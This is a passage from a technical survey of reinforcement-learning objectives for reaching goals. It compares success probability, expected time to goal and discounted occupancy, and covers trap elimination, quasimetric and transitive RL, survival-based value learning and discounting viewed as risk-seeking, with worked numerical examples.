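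Putting success strictly first can also be too cautious. A policy that succeeds 99.1% of the time after a million steps beats one that succeeds 99.0% of the time after ten, because cost matters only in an exact tie. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) instead lets the designer set an acceptable failure probability and minimises cost among the policies that stay within it. This limit is easier to interpret than D, because it is unclear how much risk a given D produces. With a limit of 10%, the agent can take Sprint. With a limit of 5%, it can toss a coin between Sprint and Detour, a policy that fails 5% of the time and averages about 23 steps when it succeeds. The best policy may therefore need to randomise, whereas maximising success probability alone never requires this under Chatterjee and colleagues' conditions.

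### Postponed arrival

One objection to maximising success probability alone is that it gives no credit for arriving sooner, so the agent may postpone the attempt forever. Teichteil-Königsbuch shows how this can happen in the example above, where the best success probability is 0.95. The starting state also has an action that leaves the agent where it is. An agent that waits one step and then sets off still has a 0.95 chance of success, so waiting is rated as highly as setting off immediately. But a policy that always waits has a success probability of 0.

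The Bellman equation has the same weakness. If P is the value of the starting state, going is worth 0.95 and waiting is worth P, so the equation becomes

P = max(0.95, P).

Every number from 0.95 to 1 is a solution. A value of 1 is consistent because the agent could wait one step and then be in a state worth 1, but no policy achieves it. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) gives a similar example in which the starting state can take any value above 0.5.

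The true success probability is the smallest solution. Value iteration finds it if every state except the goal starts at 0. In the example, the estimate then rises to 0.95 and stays there, whereas an estimate that starts at 1 stays at 1.

Estimates that start from 0 approach the answer from below, but nothing indicates how close they are. Interval iteration therefore runs a second calculation from above and stops when the two nearly meet. In the example, however, the upper calculation would stay at 1. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) solves this by first altering the problem so that the largest solution equals the smallest.

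The alteration targets end components, which are sets of states that the agent can choose never to leave. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) describes the procedure used when the objective is to maximise success probability. The procedure collapses each end component that has a way out into a single state, and merges each one that has no way out with a state that represents failure. This keeps the equation's smallest solution and removes all the others.

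Finding every end component may require examining the whole problem. The trap elimination method in Kolobov and colleagues' 2011 paper looks for them only where the search leads. It starts from optimistic estimates, which let the search ignore many states, and repeats two steps:

1. Apply the Bellman equation until the estimates stop changing.
2. Draw a graph of the actions that now look best, and look for traps, which are groups of connected states that contain no goal and that none of these actions leaves.

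If no action leads out of a trap, its states are dead ends with success probability 0. Otherwise the algorithm gives every state in the trap the value of the best action that might lead out. This is safe because the agent can move around inside the trap without lowering its probability of success, so it can reach that exit from any state in the trap. In the waiting example, the estimate starts at 1, waiting looks best, and the starting state forms a trap by itself. The only way out is to set off, which has a value of 0.95, so the estimate falls to this correct value.

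Even with correct values, the agent can still wait, because waiting and going are now both worth 0.95. The algorithm therefore builds the policy backwards from the goal. At each step, it picks a state where one of the highest-valued actions may lead to the goal or to a state that already has an assigned action, and assigns that action. Waiting in the starting state leads to neither, so the algorithm chooses going instead.

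On Exploding Blocks World, this method solved 6 of the 15 problems with 2 gigabytes of memory, and value iteration solved 4. It also solved the sixth problem faster than value iteration solved the fourth.

Trap elimination guarantees that the agent makes the attempt, but not that it does so promptly. A small cost per step, used only to break ties, fixes this. Teichteil-Königsbuch proves that if every step has a positive cost and the agent chooses only among actions that preserve the highest success probability, minimising the cost of successful runs yields a policy that achieves that probability. This rules out endless waiting, because its cost grows without limit.

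### What finite data can guarantee

The planners above know the probability of each outcome, but a reinforcement-learning agent has to estimate these probabilities from experience. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that no algorithm can guarantee learning a policy with a near-best chance of ever reaching a goal after a fixed amount of experience in an unknown environment. This is true even if the guarantee only has to hold with high probability. The amount of experience may depend on the required accuracy and the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities. LTL, or linear temporal logic, is a formal language for conditions on endless sequences of events, such as "eventually reach h" or "never enter q".

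Their argument uses two worlds that look almost the same. The agent starts in state g and has two actions. In one world, the first action leads to the goal with probability p, the second leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. In the other world, the two actions are swapped. Repeating the right action always reaches the goal eventually, however small p is, while repeating the wrong one never does.

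Until the agent leaves g for the first time, it has no evidence about which world it is in and can only guess. To be wrong with probability at most δ, it needs at least

N = log(2δ)/log(1−p)

observed steps. For δ = 0.1, this is 161 steps if p is 0.01, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be smaller still, no fixed number of steps is enough. Yang, Littman and Carbin also tested existing algorithms for values of p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the amount of experience they needed rose steeply as p fell.

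In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently reach a similar result and trace it to small errors in the agent's model of the world. Suppose an agent has to remain in a safe state forever. An action that keeps it there with probability 1 at each step always succeeds, but if the probability is even slightly lower, the agent is certain to leave eventually. An error of one in a billion can therefore make the best policy look like the worst. With discounted rewards, a small error in the model causes only a small error in the value.

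These are worst-case results, and an agent may still learn to reach its goal reliably in a particular environment. An agent that minimises expected time also faces the same difficulty as one that maximises success probability, because in the two worlds above the right action reaches the goal in 1/p steps on average and the wrong one never reaches it.

Adding a deadline restores the guarantee. Yang, Littman and Carbin prove that an LTL objective is learnable in their sense exactly when a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether a run has met it. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" meets this condition, as does training a reasoning model to give correct answers of limited length. If p is one in a million, even the right action succeeds within 100 steps only about once in 10,000 runs. Choosing the wrong action then barely lowers the probability of reaching the goal in time, so the agent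 no longer needs to know which world it is in.

Discounting also makes learning tractable, but it can change which policy is best. Suppose a slow policy has a 0.1% chance of arriving at each step, so it eventually arrives with probability 1, while a fast policy arrives at step 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise never arrives. At γ = 0.99, the slow policy has a discounted arrival value of 0.09 and the fast one 0.89. Raising γ to 0.9999 puts the slow policy ahead, by 0.91 to 0.90. But if the slow policy's chance of arriving were 0.01% per step, its value would fall to 0.50 and the fast policy would again be wrongly ranked first.

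Alur and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. No discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history of the run, has optimal policies that maximise the success probability under all possible transition probabilities. A large enough γ works in any one environment, but the threshold depends on the probabilities the agent has yet to learn. A reward of 1 per step after arrival, averaged over an endless run without discounting, equals the success probability, but it is just as sensitive to small errors in the model.

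The required γ can vary widely. Teichteil-Königsbuch ran planners that minimise discounted cost, and the planners achieved the highest success probability with any γ above 0.3 on one competition problem and any γ above 0.95 on another. In a grid world he designed so that some dead ends cost more per step than others, they did not achieve this even with γ above 0.99.

The designer can also supply information about the environment. Yang, Littman and Carbin cite an algorithm whose guarantee depends on knowing a lower limit for the probability of any possible transition. If that limit is 0.01, for example, an action that can lead out of a state has less than a 1% chance of failing to do so in 459 tries. An agent that has tried the action that many times without leaving can therefore conclude, with some confidence, that the action never leads out. Such a limit is easy to state for a board game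 with dice, but much harder for a robot that might break down once in a million steps.

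## The case for minimising the time to the goal

Many tasks are worth more the sooner the agent finishes them, and the expected time to the goal directly measures how quickly it does so. Eaton and Zadeh first formulated this objective for a pursuer trying to intercept a randomly moving target in the shortest average time. They treated the two positions together as a single state, which made the pursuit an ordinary problem of reaching a goal. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis later worked out the general theory in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (1991) and gave the problem its current name, the stochastic shortest path problem.

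### When the problem is well posed

In a stochastic shortest path problem every action has a cost, the goal is absorbing and free, and the agent minimises its expected total cost without discounting. If every action costs 1, the total cost is the hitting time T. A policy is proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state, and improper otherwise. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis assume two conditions:

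1. At least one policy is proper.
2. Every improper policy has infinite expected cost from at least one starting state.

On an ordinary road map, where nothing is random, the first condition means that some route leads to the destination from everywhere. The second means that every loop that misses the destination has positive length. The theory allows negative costs, so without this second condition an agent could drive round a negative loop forever, lowering its total cost each time. If every step costs 1, the second condition holds automatically, because an improper policy has some chance of never reaching the destination and accumulating cost forever. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) makes the same point for any costs above a positive minimum.

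Under these conditions, the best expected costs are the only solution of the Bellman equation, and value iteration finds them from any starting estimates. (With infinitely many actions, the proof needs a further technical assumption.) Some proper policy is also optimal, which rules out the endless waiting of the previous section. There, waiting was free and the Bellman equation had many solutions. In an example from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, the agent can stay where it is at a cost of 1 or go to the goal at a cost of 2, so the expected cost J of its state satisfies

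J = min(1 + J, 2).

The only solution is J = 2. Value iteration starting from 0 moves to 1 and then to 2, and starting from 50 it drops to 2 in one update.

The first condition is much harder to meet. A proper policy must reach the goal from every state, so a single dead end violates the condition. Expected time is still a usable objective when the agent can avoid the dead ends, but not when every policy has some risk of failure. The objective is therefore better suited to a warehouse robot that staff can always set upright than to a rover on Mars.

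### What a step count offers

Steps are easy to understand. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, anyone with a stopwatch can check that the Detour route from the first section takes 40 steps. To work out the same number from the route's log occupancy of −0.402, a reader has to know that γ is 0.99. A designer can also convert steps into battery charge or wages, and does not have to choose a discount factor.

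Expected times also add up along a route. If an agent first goes to a waypoint w and then on to the goal g, its expected total time is the sum of the expected times for the two legs, even when both are random. Going through w is one of the options open to the agent, so the best route can't take longer on average. Writing d\*(s, g) for the smallest expected time from s to g, this gives the triangle inequality:

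d\*(s, g) ≤ d\*(s, w) + d\*(w, g).

Suppose a robot has gone from the loading bay to the lift in 30 steps and, on another day, from the lift to the office in 20. It has never gone from the loading bay to the office, but if nothing is random it can conclude that the trip takes at most 50 steps. So an agent can plan long routes from short pieces of experience.

Expected times add up across the legs of a route, and so do the logarithms of discounted arrival values, because the values themselves multiply. Myers and colleagues base their successor distance on a similar relation.

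### Distances in deep learning

*Search on the Replay Buffer* uses learned distances to plan. The agent learns to predict the number of steps between states, then builds a graph of its past observations, linking those whose predicted distance is below some limit. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest path through this graph, and the learned policy follows the path from one waypoint to the next. In simple two-dimensional mazes, the policy alone failed at distant goals, but with the search it reached goals more than 100 steps away.

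However, the plan depends on accurate predictions. If the network wrongly predicts that two distant states are close together, the search sends the agent through this "wormhole". The method therefore combines the predictions of several networks, which was crucial on tasks with camera images.

Later methods built the triangle inequality into the network. A quasimetric is a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality and is 0 from any state to itself, but may differ by direction, as when a hill takes longer to climb than to descend. In 2023, Tongzhou Wang and three colleagues introduced quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), which trains a network whose output is a quasimetric for any weights. According to *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026), QRL assumes deterministic transitions, a penalty of 1 per step and no discounting.

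QRL learns the shortest-path distance by limiting the distance across each recorded transition to at most 1 while pushing other pairs of states as far apart as possible. By the triangle inequality, two states joined by a chain of 50 recorded steps can be at most 50 apart. Training increases the distance between two states until it equals the length of the shortest chain joining them.

*Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the triangle inequality to update values. In a deterministic environment, the best discounted arrival value is V(s, g) = γ^(d\*(s, g)), so the inequality becomes V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g). The method estimates the value of a long stretch by multiplying the values of two shorter ones. Temporal-difference learning moves information back one step per update, so a goal 1,000 steps away needs about 1,000 successive updates, and errors carry over from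 each update to the next. Joining two halves at a time takes about 10 successive updates in the best case, since 2^10 is 1,024.

Park and colleagues tested this on very large fixed datasets. In a maze where a simulated humanoid may need 3,000 steps to reach the goal, Transitive RL succeeded 79% of the time and QRL 3%. On two button-pressing puzzles with a robot arm, Transitive RL succeeded 97% and 51% of the time, while QRL never did. Building the triangle inequality into a network is evidently not enough for it to learn accurate distances on tasks this hard.

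QRL did much better on a task that tests whether an agent can join known segments. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury et al., 2026) compared ten methods on mazes where each recorded trip covers only four cells and the agent may have to join up to eight trips. With a point-shaped agent in a large maze, QRL reached 84%, and none of the others exceeded 34%. The advantage disappeared on tasks with legged robots, where QRL scored 18% at best. Transitive RL averaged under 10% on these datasets because it learns values only for pairs of states from the same recorded trip.

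### The luckiest route

Both QRL and Transitive RL assume that the environment is deterministic. Chowdhury and colleagues show how this assumption can fail, using a teleporter that sends the agent with equal probability to a room one step from the goal or to the far end of a ten-step corridor. Including the teleport step, the trip takes 2 or 11 steps, for an average of 6.5. Transitive RL joins recorded transitions as if the agent could choose where it lands, so it estimates 2 steps. The correct discounted arrival value at γ = 0.99 corresponds to 6.4 steps.

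More data does not correct this error, because the update rule converges to the length of the luckiest route. The error starts in the values for single steps and carries over to the longer estimates. It does not come from the triangle inequality, which still holds for correct values when outcomes are random. GTRL corrects the single-step values with a target that averages over the possible next states. In mazes with a teleporter that sometimes leads to a dead end, it succeeded 42.2% of the time on average, compared with 32.5% for Transitive RL and 14.2% for QRL.

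GTRL maximises the discounted arrival value, not the negative of expected time. Other recent work also changes the objective while keeping the geometry of shortest paths. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) maximises a discounted likelihood of reaching the goal and stores the result as a quasimetric. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines quasimetrics with contrastive learning. *NFTR* (2026) uses the triangle inequality to measure how far a subgoal takes the agent out of its way, and does not need exact distances. *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the older aim of minimising undiscounted cost, and constrains the learned distance with an equation from continuous-time control.

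### Distances that leave out failures

A simpler way to learn distances is to take two states from the same recorded episode and train a network to predict the number of steps between them. *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021) defines the resulting dynamical distance as the expected number of steps from one state to the other, given that the agent visited both in the same episode. This expectation therefore excludes episodes in which the agent never reached the second state.

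Ravi Tej Akella's 2023 thesis, *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an agent that minimises learned distance prefers an action that usually fails. Action 1 reaches the goal in one step with probability p = 0.1 and otherwise traps the agent forever. Action 2 always reaches the goal in two steps. The agent learns distances only from trips that reach the goal, so it learns a distance of 1 for action 1 and 2 for action 2, and prefers action 1. The distances would be the same if p were one in a million.

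Now suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step before it arrives, discounted at γ = 0.99. The values of the two actions are

action 1: −(1 − γp)/(1 − γ) = −(1 − 0.099)/0.01 = −90.1

action 2: −(1 + γ) = −1.99.

The gap grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Action 2 is only one step slower, so it is better whenever p is below γ. A 2% risk of the trap is enough to rule out action 1.

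Akella also proves that these distances can violate the triangle inequality. In the thesis's second example, the agent has no choices and moves at random. From the start, it goes either to state B or onto a side path that always reaches the goal three steps after the start. From B, it either reaches the goal on the next step or falls into a trap. If the odds are even at both points, then in four typical runs, one arrives through B in 2 steps, two arrive by the side path in 3 steps, and one never arrives. The learned distance from the start to the goal averages only the runs that arrive, so it is (2 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2.67. The distance from the start to B is 1, and the distance from B to the goal is also 1, again because trapped runs are left out. These two distances add up to 2, which is less than the supposed shortest distance of 2.67.

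Distances that violate the triangle inequality cannot be the optimal values of any reward function, because optimal goal-reaching values always satisfy it. Joining segments also becomes dangerous, since a planner that adds up learned distances will favour the route through B because failures on that route are missing from the data.

### A probability for each number of steps

Akella's solution is to predict the probability of being at the goal after each number of steps. The critic has a separate output C[h] for each delay h. It learns to tell the state that really came h steps later from a random state, and the best possible output satisfies

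C[h] / (1 − C[h]) = P(s_(t+h) = g | s, a) / p(g),

where p(g) is the goal's share of the random states. This is contrastive reinforcement learning with one classifier for each delay. Adding up the ratios with weights (1−γ)γ^(h−1) gives the discounted occupancy of the goal, divided by p(g). The implementation has 21 outputs, the last of which covers all delays of 21 steps or more.

Each output goes through a sigmoid, so it can be high or low regardless of the others. An ordinary distance classifier uses a softmax, which forces the outputs to sum to 1. The softmax outputs give the probability of each arrival time assuming the agent arrives, and leave out the chance that it never does.

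Suppose one action gives a 1% chance of being at the goal after one step and no chance later, while another puts the agent at the goal for certain after one step and keeps it there. After normalisation, the first action has all its probability on step 1, so its average distance is 1. The second has its probability spread over many steps, so its average distance is greater than 1 and it looks worse. Without normalisation, the first action has a probability of 0.01 at step 1 and 0 at every later step, while the second has a probability of 1 at every step, so the second is clearly better. The designer can drop the softmax and still recover the distances by normalising the predictions afterwards.

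In 2023, Akella compared the methods on three simulated robot tasks. Distance regression succeeded only on the easiest, moving a gripper to a given position, and failed at pushing a block with either of two robot arms. The sigmoid classifier solved all three tasks and the softmax classifier solved none. Distance regression's results fit the theory that distance learning ignores risk. Although the physics was deterministic, the policy picked its actions partly at random, and a badly judged push could knock the block off the table. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the softmax, because only the sigmoid classifier trained on random states as negative examples.

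On harder tasks, the new critic also did better than ordinary contrastive reinforcement learning and C-learning, beating the stronger of the two by 24% at pushing a block and by 20% at moving one between bins. Akella then required the estimates to be consistent over time, so that the probability of being at the goal in ten steps should match the probability, estimated one step later, of being there in nine. Applying this rule over several steps at once brought further gains of 16% on the harder pushing task and 13% on the bin task. In a simulated driving test, however, the agent took nearly twice as many steps as one rewarded for progress.

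More recent results for distance regression are better. In Park and colleagues' giant humanoid maze, a version that predicts γ^k for states k steps apart succeeded 79% of the time, the same as Transitive RL. On the two puzzles it reached 47% and 37%. They acknowledge that the method is biased when the environment or the recorded behaviour is random. But their test had a deterministic environment, a huge dataset and a policy trained to stay close to the recorded actions, which probably kept the agent away from risks that the distances leave out. Akella's robot results therefore do not show that distance regression fails in general, although the trap example still shows what it gets wrong.

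### Learning from unfinished trips

The trap example counts against one way of estimating distance, not against minimising the time to the goal. The true expected times of the two actions are infinity and 2, so an agent that minimised expected time would choose correctly. Akella accepts expected time as an objective when arrival is certain, and proves that minimising it in that case maximises a lower bound on log occupancy.

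Akella sees two obstacles to the obvious repair of training on failures as well. An agent can never observe that a goal is unreachable, however long it tries, and a network can't learn to output an infinite distance. *Distance Weighted Supervised Learning for Offline Interaction Data* (Hejna, Gao and Sadigh, 2023) had trained a network to predict the whole distribution of step counts, but still only for pairs of states from the same trip.

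Survival analysis, a branch of statistics often used in medicine, offers a way round the first obstacle. If a patient is still alive when a five-year clinical trial ends, we know only that the patient's survival time is more than five years. Statisticians call such an observation censored and still use the lower bound it provides. *SVL* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Schramm and colleagues, 2026) treats trips in the same way, with arrival at the goal in place of death. A recorded trip gives an exact arrival time for any state it passes through, when that state is taken as the goal. If the trip ends after c steps without reaching the goal, it shows that T is greater than c.

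The network predicts the hazard, which is the probability of arriving at step t for an agent that has not arrived earlier:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t).

For an agent that starts outside the goal, the survival probability, the chance of still not having arrived after t steps, is then

S(t) = P(T > t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

A trip that arrives at step τ has probability S(τ−1) × h(τ), and one that ends unfinished after c steps has probability S(c). Training adjusts the network to make the recorded trips as probable as possible. The value of a state follows from the survival probabilities:

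value = −[S(0) + γS(1) + γ²S(2) + …].

With γ = 1, the sum in brackets is exactly the expected time to goal.

Suppose 100 trips start with action 1 in the trap example, each lasting up to 50 steps. Ten arrive at step 1 and 90 never arrive. Distance regression uses only the ten that arrive. The survival method estimates a hazard of 10/100 = 0.1 at step 1 and 0/90 = 0 at each step from 2 to 50, so S(t) falls to 0.9 and stays there through step 50. If it remains at 0.9 forever, the value is −(1 + 0.9 × 99) = −90.1, which is correct. The same formula gives −1.99 for action 2.

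About 54 of the 90.1 points come from steps after the fiftieth, which no trip covered, so the result depends on the model's assumptions about those steps. One version of SVL ignores them, as does *ChronoSRL* (2026), a related method. In the example, ignoring them lowers the total for action 1 to about 36, still far above 1.99. Two other versions of SVL group the steps into intervals that lengthen with time and extend the last one indefinitely. All three versions performed about equally well in robot mazes.

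SVL removes the second obstacle, infinite distance, by discounting. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for never arriving is 100 points. But discounting also makes SVL rank policies by their discounted arrival value, so of the three routes in the first section it would choose Sprint, not Detour. SVL therefore corrects the estimates but still does not optimise the original objective. It also ignores what happens after arrival, although *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, by Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues, adds a requirement to stay at the goal.

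SVL works best on long routes. In a giant maze with a simulated humanoid, it succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 12% for a method that had the same two-level policy but learned values by temporal differences. Without the two-level policy, SVL scored 45%, and contrastive reinforcement learning with an identical policy network scored 7%. Results on other tasks were mixed. On a task that required joining short recorded trips in a large maze, SVL scored 31% and the two-level temporal-difference method scored 67%. On moving a cube with a robot arm, SVL scored 14% and a simpler temporal-difference method scored 68%.

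The largest gains came in mazes without random transitions, so they are mainly evidence for learning values without repeated updates. In the maze with a random teleporter, where counting failures should matter most, SVL scored 50%, compared with 36% for the two-level temporal-difference method and 53% for contrastive reinforcement learning.

The statistics also require that the reason a trip ends is unrelated to how close the agent was to succeeding. A fixed time limit meets this requirement, but a crash does not. Suppose 50 of 100 trips end in a crash at step 5 and the other 50 arrive at step 20. If the crashes count as censored, only 50 trips remain under observation at step 20 and all of them arrive, so the estimated hazard is 1. The model then predicts certain arrival for a policy that fails half the time, just as distance regression would. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues leave such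 cases to future work and suggest a competing-risks model, which would treat a crash as a separate outcome. Training on occupancy does not avoid the problem either. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) finds that contrastive reinforcement learning also overestimates values when failure ends the episode, because the calculation omits the time after the failure.

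## How chance separates the three objectives

The comparisons below assume that the agent stays at the goal once it arrives. Its discounted occupancy then equals its discounted arrival value, E[γ^T], and all three objectives depend only on the distribution of the arrival time T. They conflict only if T varies from run to run.

### When nothing is left to chance

If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, T is a fixed number and

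log occupancy = log γ^T = T × log γ.

The shortest route is then best by all three measures, as the first section showed. A route that never arrives has an occupancy of 0, which is less than γ^T for any finite T, so the agent reaches the goal whenever it can.

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) study controllers that must reach a target region without first entering an unsafe one. They prove that, for every discount factor β between 0 and 1, the best discounted arrival value from a state is β^d, where d is the length of the shortest safe route, or 0 if there is no safe route. An action is optimal exactly when it lowers d by one, so the best policy follows a shortest safe route. If the objective is success probability alone, any action that keeps safe arrival possible is optimal.

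Yun and colleagues use this objective to train a backup policy for a simulated drone. The drone may attempt a manoeuvre only while the backup policy could still bring it to a known safe region within a fixed time. The fastest policy can do this from the most states, so here the shortest route also maximises P(T ≤ H), the chance of arriving within H steps. The trained policy recovered the drone from 84% of the states that mattered for the task, compared with 60% for a hand-designed policy.

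Many researchers rely on this equivalence. Chowdhury and colleagues note that work on learning to reach goals from fixed datasets has traditionally assumed deterministic environments. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) makes the same assumption and converts the best value V to the shortest distance with the formula log V / log γ. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this conversion to plan routes with learned values. For agents that lose one point per step, it replaces V in the formula with 1 + (1−γ)V. When arrival times vary, both conversions generally give neither the shortest time nor the average.

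The policy has to be deterministic too. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between a 5-step route and an 85-step route has a random arrival time even in a deterministic environment. The best policy never needs to choose at random in such an environment, but agents in training often act partly at random.

### The order of the average and the logarithm

Now suppose the agent is certain to arrive, but at a time that varies. Jensen's inequality states that, for a concave function such as the logarithm, the function of an average is at least as large as the average of the function. Applying it to γ^T gives

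log E[γ^T] ≥ E[log γ^T] = E[T] × log γ.

Akella derives this inequality in *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. The left side is log occupancy, and the right side is expected time multiplied by a negative constant. They are equal only if T does not vary. The two objectives differ only in whether the logarithm is taken after averaging or before.

The inequality guarantees that a policy with a short expected time has a reasonably high log occupancy, but not that it has the highest. At γ = 0.99, both sides are −0.402 for Detour, which always takes 40 steps. For Coin flip, which takes 5 or 85 steps with equal probability, the right-hand side is 45 × log 0.99 = −0.452 and the left-hand side is −0.374. Coin flip therefore scores higher than Detour when the average is taken before the logarithm, as in log occupancy, and lower when the order is reversed.

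The order of averaging and taking the logarithm also explains why a risk of failure makes expected time infinite but leaves log occupancy finite. A failed run contributes 0 to the average of γ^T but minus infinity to the average of the logarithms.

Contrastive reinforcement learning uses both orders, one for chance in the environment and the other for the agent's own random actions, as the earlier bridge example showed. Training favours Coin flip over Detour if a traffic light determines whether the agent takes 5 or 85 steps, but favours Detour if the agent's own first action determines this with equal odds. An agent with full control would take the 5-step route every time, so the difference matters only when exploration or imprecise control makes its actions partly random.

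### What a gamble over time is worth

It helps to express log occupancy in steps. The certain delay equivalent C of a policy is the fixed arrival time that has the same discounted arrival value as the policy's random one. Solving γ^C = E[γ^T] gives

C = log E[γ^T] / log γ.

A policy with a higher log occupancy has a lower C. By Jensen's inequality, C is at most E[T]. For Coin flip at γ = 0.99, C is 37.2 steps even though E[T] is 45, so an agent that maximises log occupancy chooses Coin flip over Detour, which always takes 40 steps.

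This is because γ^T falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Arriving at step 5 instead of step 40 raises γ^T from 0.669 to 0.951, a gain of 0.282. Arriving at step 85 instead of step 40 lowers it to 0.426, a loss of 0.243. Arriving 35 steps earlier therefore raises γ^T by more than arriving 45 steps later lowers it.

A short calculation shows what the agent gives up for such gambles. Write λ = −log γ, so that γ^T = e^(−λT). When λT is small,

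e^(−λT) ≈ 1 − λT + λ²T²/2.

Taking the average, then the logarithm (using log(1+x) ≈ x − x²/2), and dividing by log γ = −λ gives

C ≈ E[T] − (λ/2) × Var(T),

where Var(T) is the variance of the arrival time. Coin flip's times lie 40 steps either side of the average, so its variance is 1,600. With λ = 0.01005, the correction is 8.0 steps and C comes to about 37.0, close to the exact 37.2. Variance lowers C, so an agent that maximises log occupancy will accept a longer average time in exchange for a more variable one.

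The approximation fails when arrival times are spread too widely. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a policy arrives at step 1 with probability 0.9 and at step 1,001 with probability 0.1. Its arrival time has a mean of 101 steps and a variance of 90,000, so the approximation gives C = −351. The exact value is 11.5, so the agent would choose this policy over a certain arrival at step 12. It would make the same choice even if the slow runs never arrived, because γ^1001 is close to 0.

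### Discounting as an attitude to risk

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a value to each outcome. An agent that maximises average utility is risk-averse if the function is concave and risk-seeking if it is convex. An agent that maximises the average of γ^T is therefore risk-seeking about time, because γ^T is convex in T.

Exponential functions of this form have a long history in planning. Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972) developed methods for maximising the certain equivalent of a random reward when the agent's sensitivity to risk is constant. Koenig and Simmons's *Utility-Based Planning* (1993) extended this work to goal-reaching problems. If every action has a reward of −1, its utility function for risk-seeking agents is γ^T. Koenig and Liu's *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*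 (2002) describes a discounting agent as one with a convex exponential utility, which makes it "optimistic in the face of uncertainty".

With exponential utility, an agent can choose its next action without considering how many steps it has already taken. Delaying every outcome by k steps multiplies E[γ^T] by γ^k and raises C by exactly k, so the ranking of the options stays the same. Koenig and Simmons point out that only linear and exponential utilities have this property. In their counterexample, the utility is minus the square root of the total cost, and the agent chooses between a certain cost of 0.48 and a coin toss between 0.10 and 1.00. It prefers the coin toss if it has already incurred a cost of 0.10, but switches to the certain cost if it has incurred 1.00. Such an agent has to keep track of its past costs, which can make planning far slower.

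How much the risk-seeking matters depends on the task. Koenig and Simmons give the example of a robot that must arrange and colour blocks. Painting a block takes three minutes and always works. Moving one takes a minute, but the block lands where the robot intended only 10% of the time. The safest plan always takes six minutes. The boldest plan takes 21 minutes on average, but only three with luck. If γ is the discount per minute, the safest plan is best for any γ above about 0.39, and the boldest is best only below about 0.01. At γ = 0.99, discounting doesn't change the choice, because the likely delays are short compared with the effective horizon of 100 minutes.

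Koenig and Simmons also give a planning method that matches the random-halting view of discounting. For actions that take one step each, the planner multiplies the probability of every outcome by γ and sends the agent to a dead end with the remaining probability. For example, if a block move succeeds with probability 0.1 and drops the block with probability 0.9, setting γ = 0.5 changes these probabilities to 0.05 and 0.45, and the run ends with probability 0.5. The chance of reaching the goal in the altered problem equals E[γ^T] in the original. Any method for maximising success probability can therefore maximise discounted arrival value, as long as it can handle unavoidable dead ends.

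A risk-averse version would replace γ with a number G greater than 1 and minimise the average of G^T. If the agent has any chance of never arriving, this average is infinite, and so is the expected time. Among exponential and linear utilities, only the risk-seeking ones give a finite score to a plan that may fail. A designer who wants to penalise variable arrival times and also compare plans that may fail needs a different kind of utility.

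In ordinary goal-reaching, choosing the discount factor γ also sets the agent's attitude to risk. The wider theory treats the two as separate settings, and the survey *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) has a parameter for each. When the risk parameter is small, the criterion is roughly the mean reward minus half the parameter times the variance. A positive parameter makes the agent risk-averse and a negative one makes it risk-seeking. Applied to a reward of −T, the formula for C above corresponds to a risk parameter of −λ. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) develops learning algorithms for problems with both discounting and exponential utility.

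### The chance of never arriving

Let q be the success probability. Runs that fail add nothing to the average, so

E[γ^T] = q × E[γ^T given arrival].

*ChronoSRL* splits its value function in a similar way, into the probability of reaching the goal within a time window and the time taken when the agent does reach it. In steps, the equation becomes

C = C_arrival + log(1/q)/λ,

where C_arrival is the certain delay equivalent of the successful runs alone. The risk of failure adds a fixed number of steps, however long the route is. At γ = 0.99, a 10% risk adds 10.5 steps and a 50% risk adds 69. Sprint, which takes 5 steps but fails 10% of the time, therefore has a C of 15.5 and ranks ahead of Coin flip at 37.2 and Detour at 40.

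When γ is close to 1, γ^T is approximately 1 − (1−γ)T, which gives

E[γ^T] ≈ q × (1 − (1−γ) × E[T given arrival]).

As γ approaches 1, the part in brackets also approaches 1, so the policy with the larger q eventually ranks higher. If two policies have the same q, the one with the shorter average time over successful runs ranks higher. This is the success-first ranking from the section on maximising the probability of arrival. Freire and Delgado call it the dual criterion in *GUBS*. If the policies also tie on average time, the one with more variable arrival times ranks higher, so the agent remains slightly risk-seeking for every γ below 1. How close γ must be to 1 for this ranking to hold depends on the problem.

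Unlike expected time, the limit can also rank policies that all carry some risk of failure. Their values of C grow without bound as γ approaches 1, but C grows faster for policies with a lower q.

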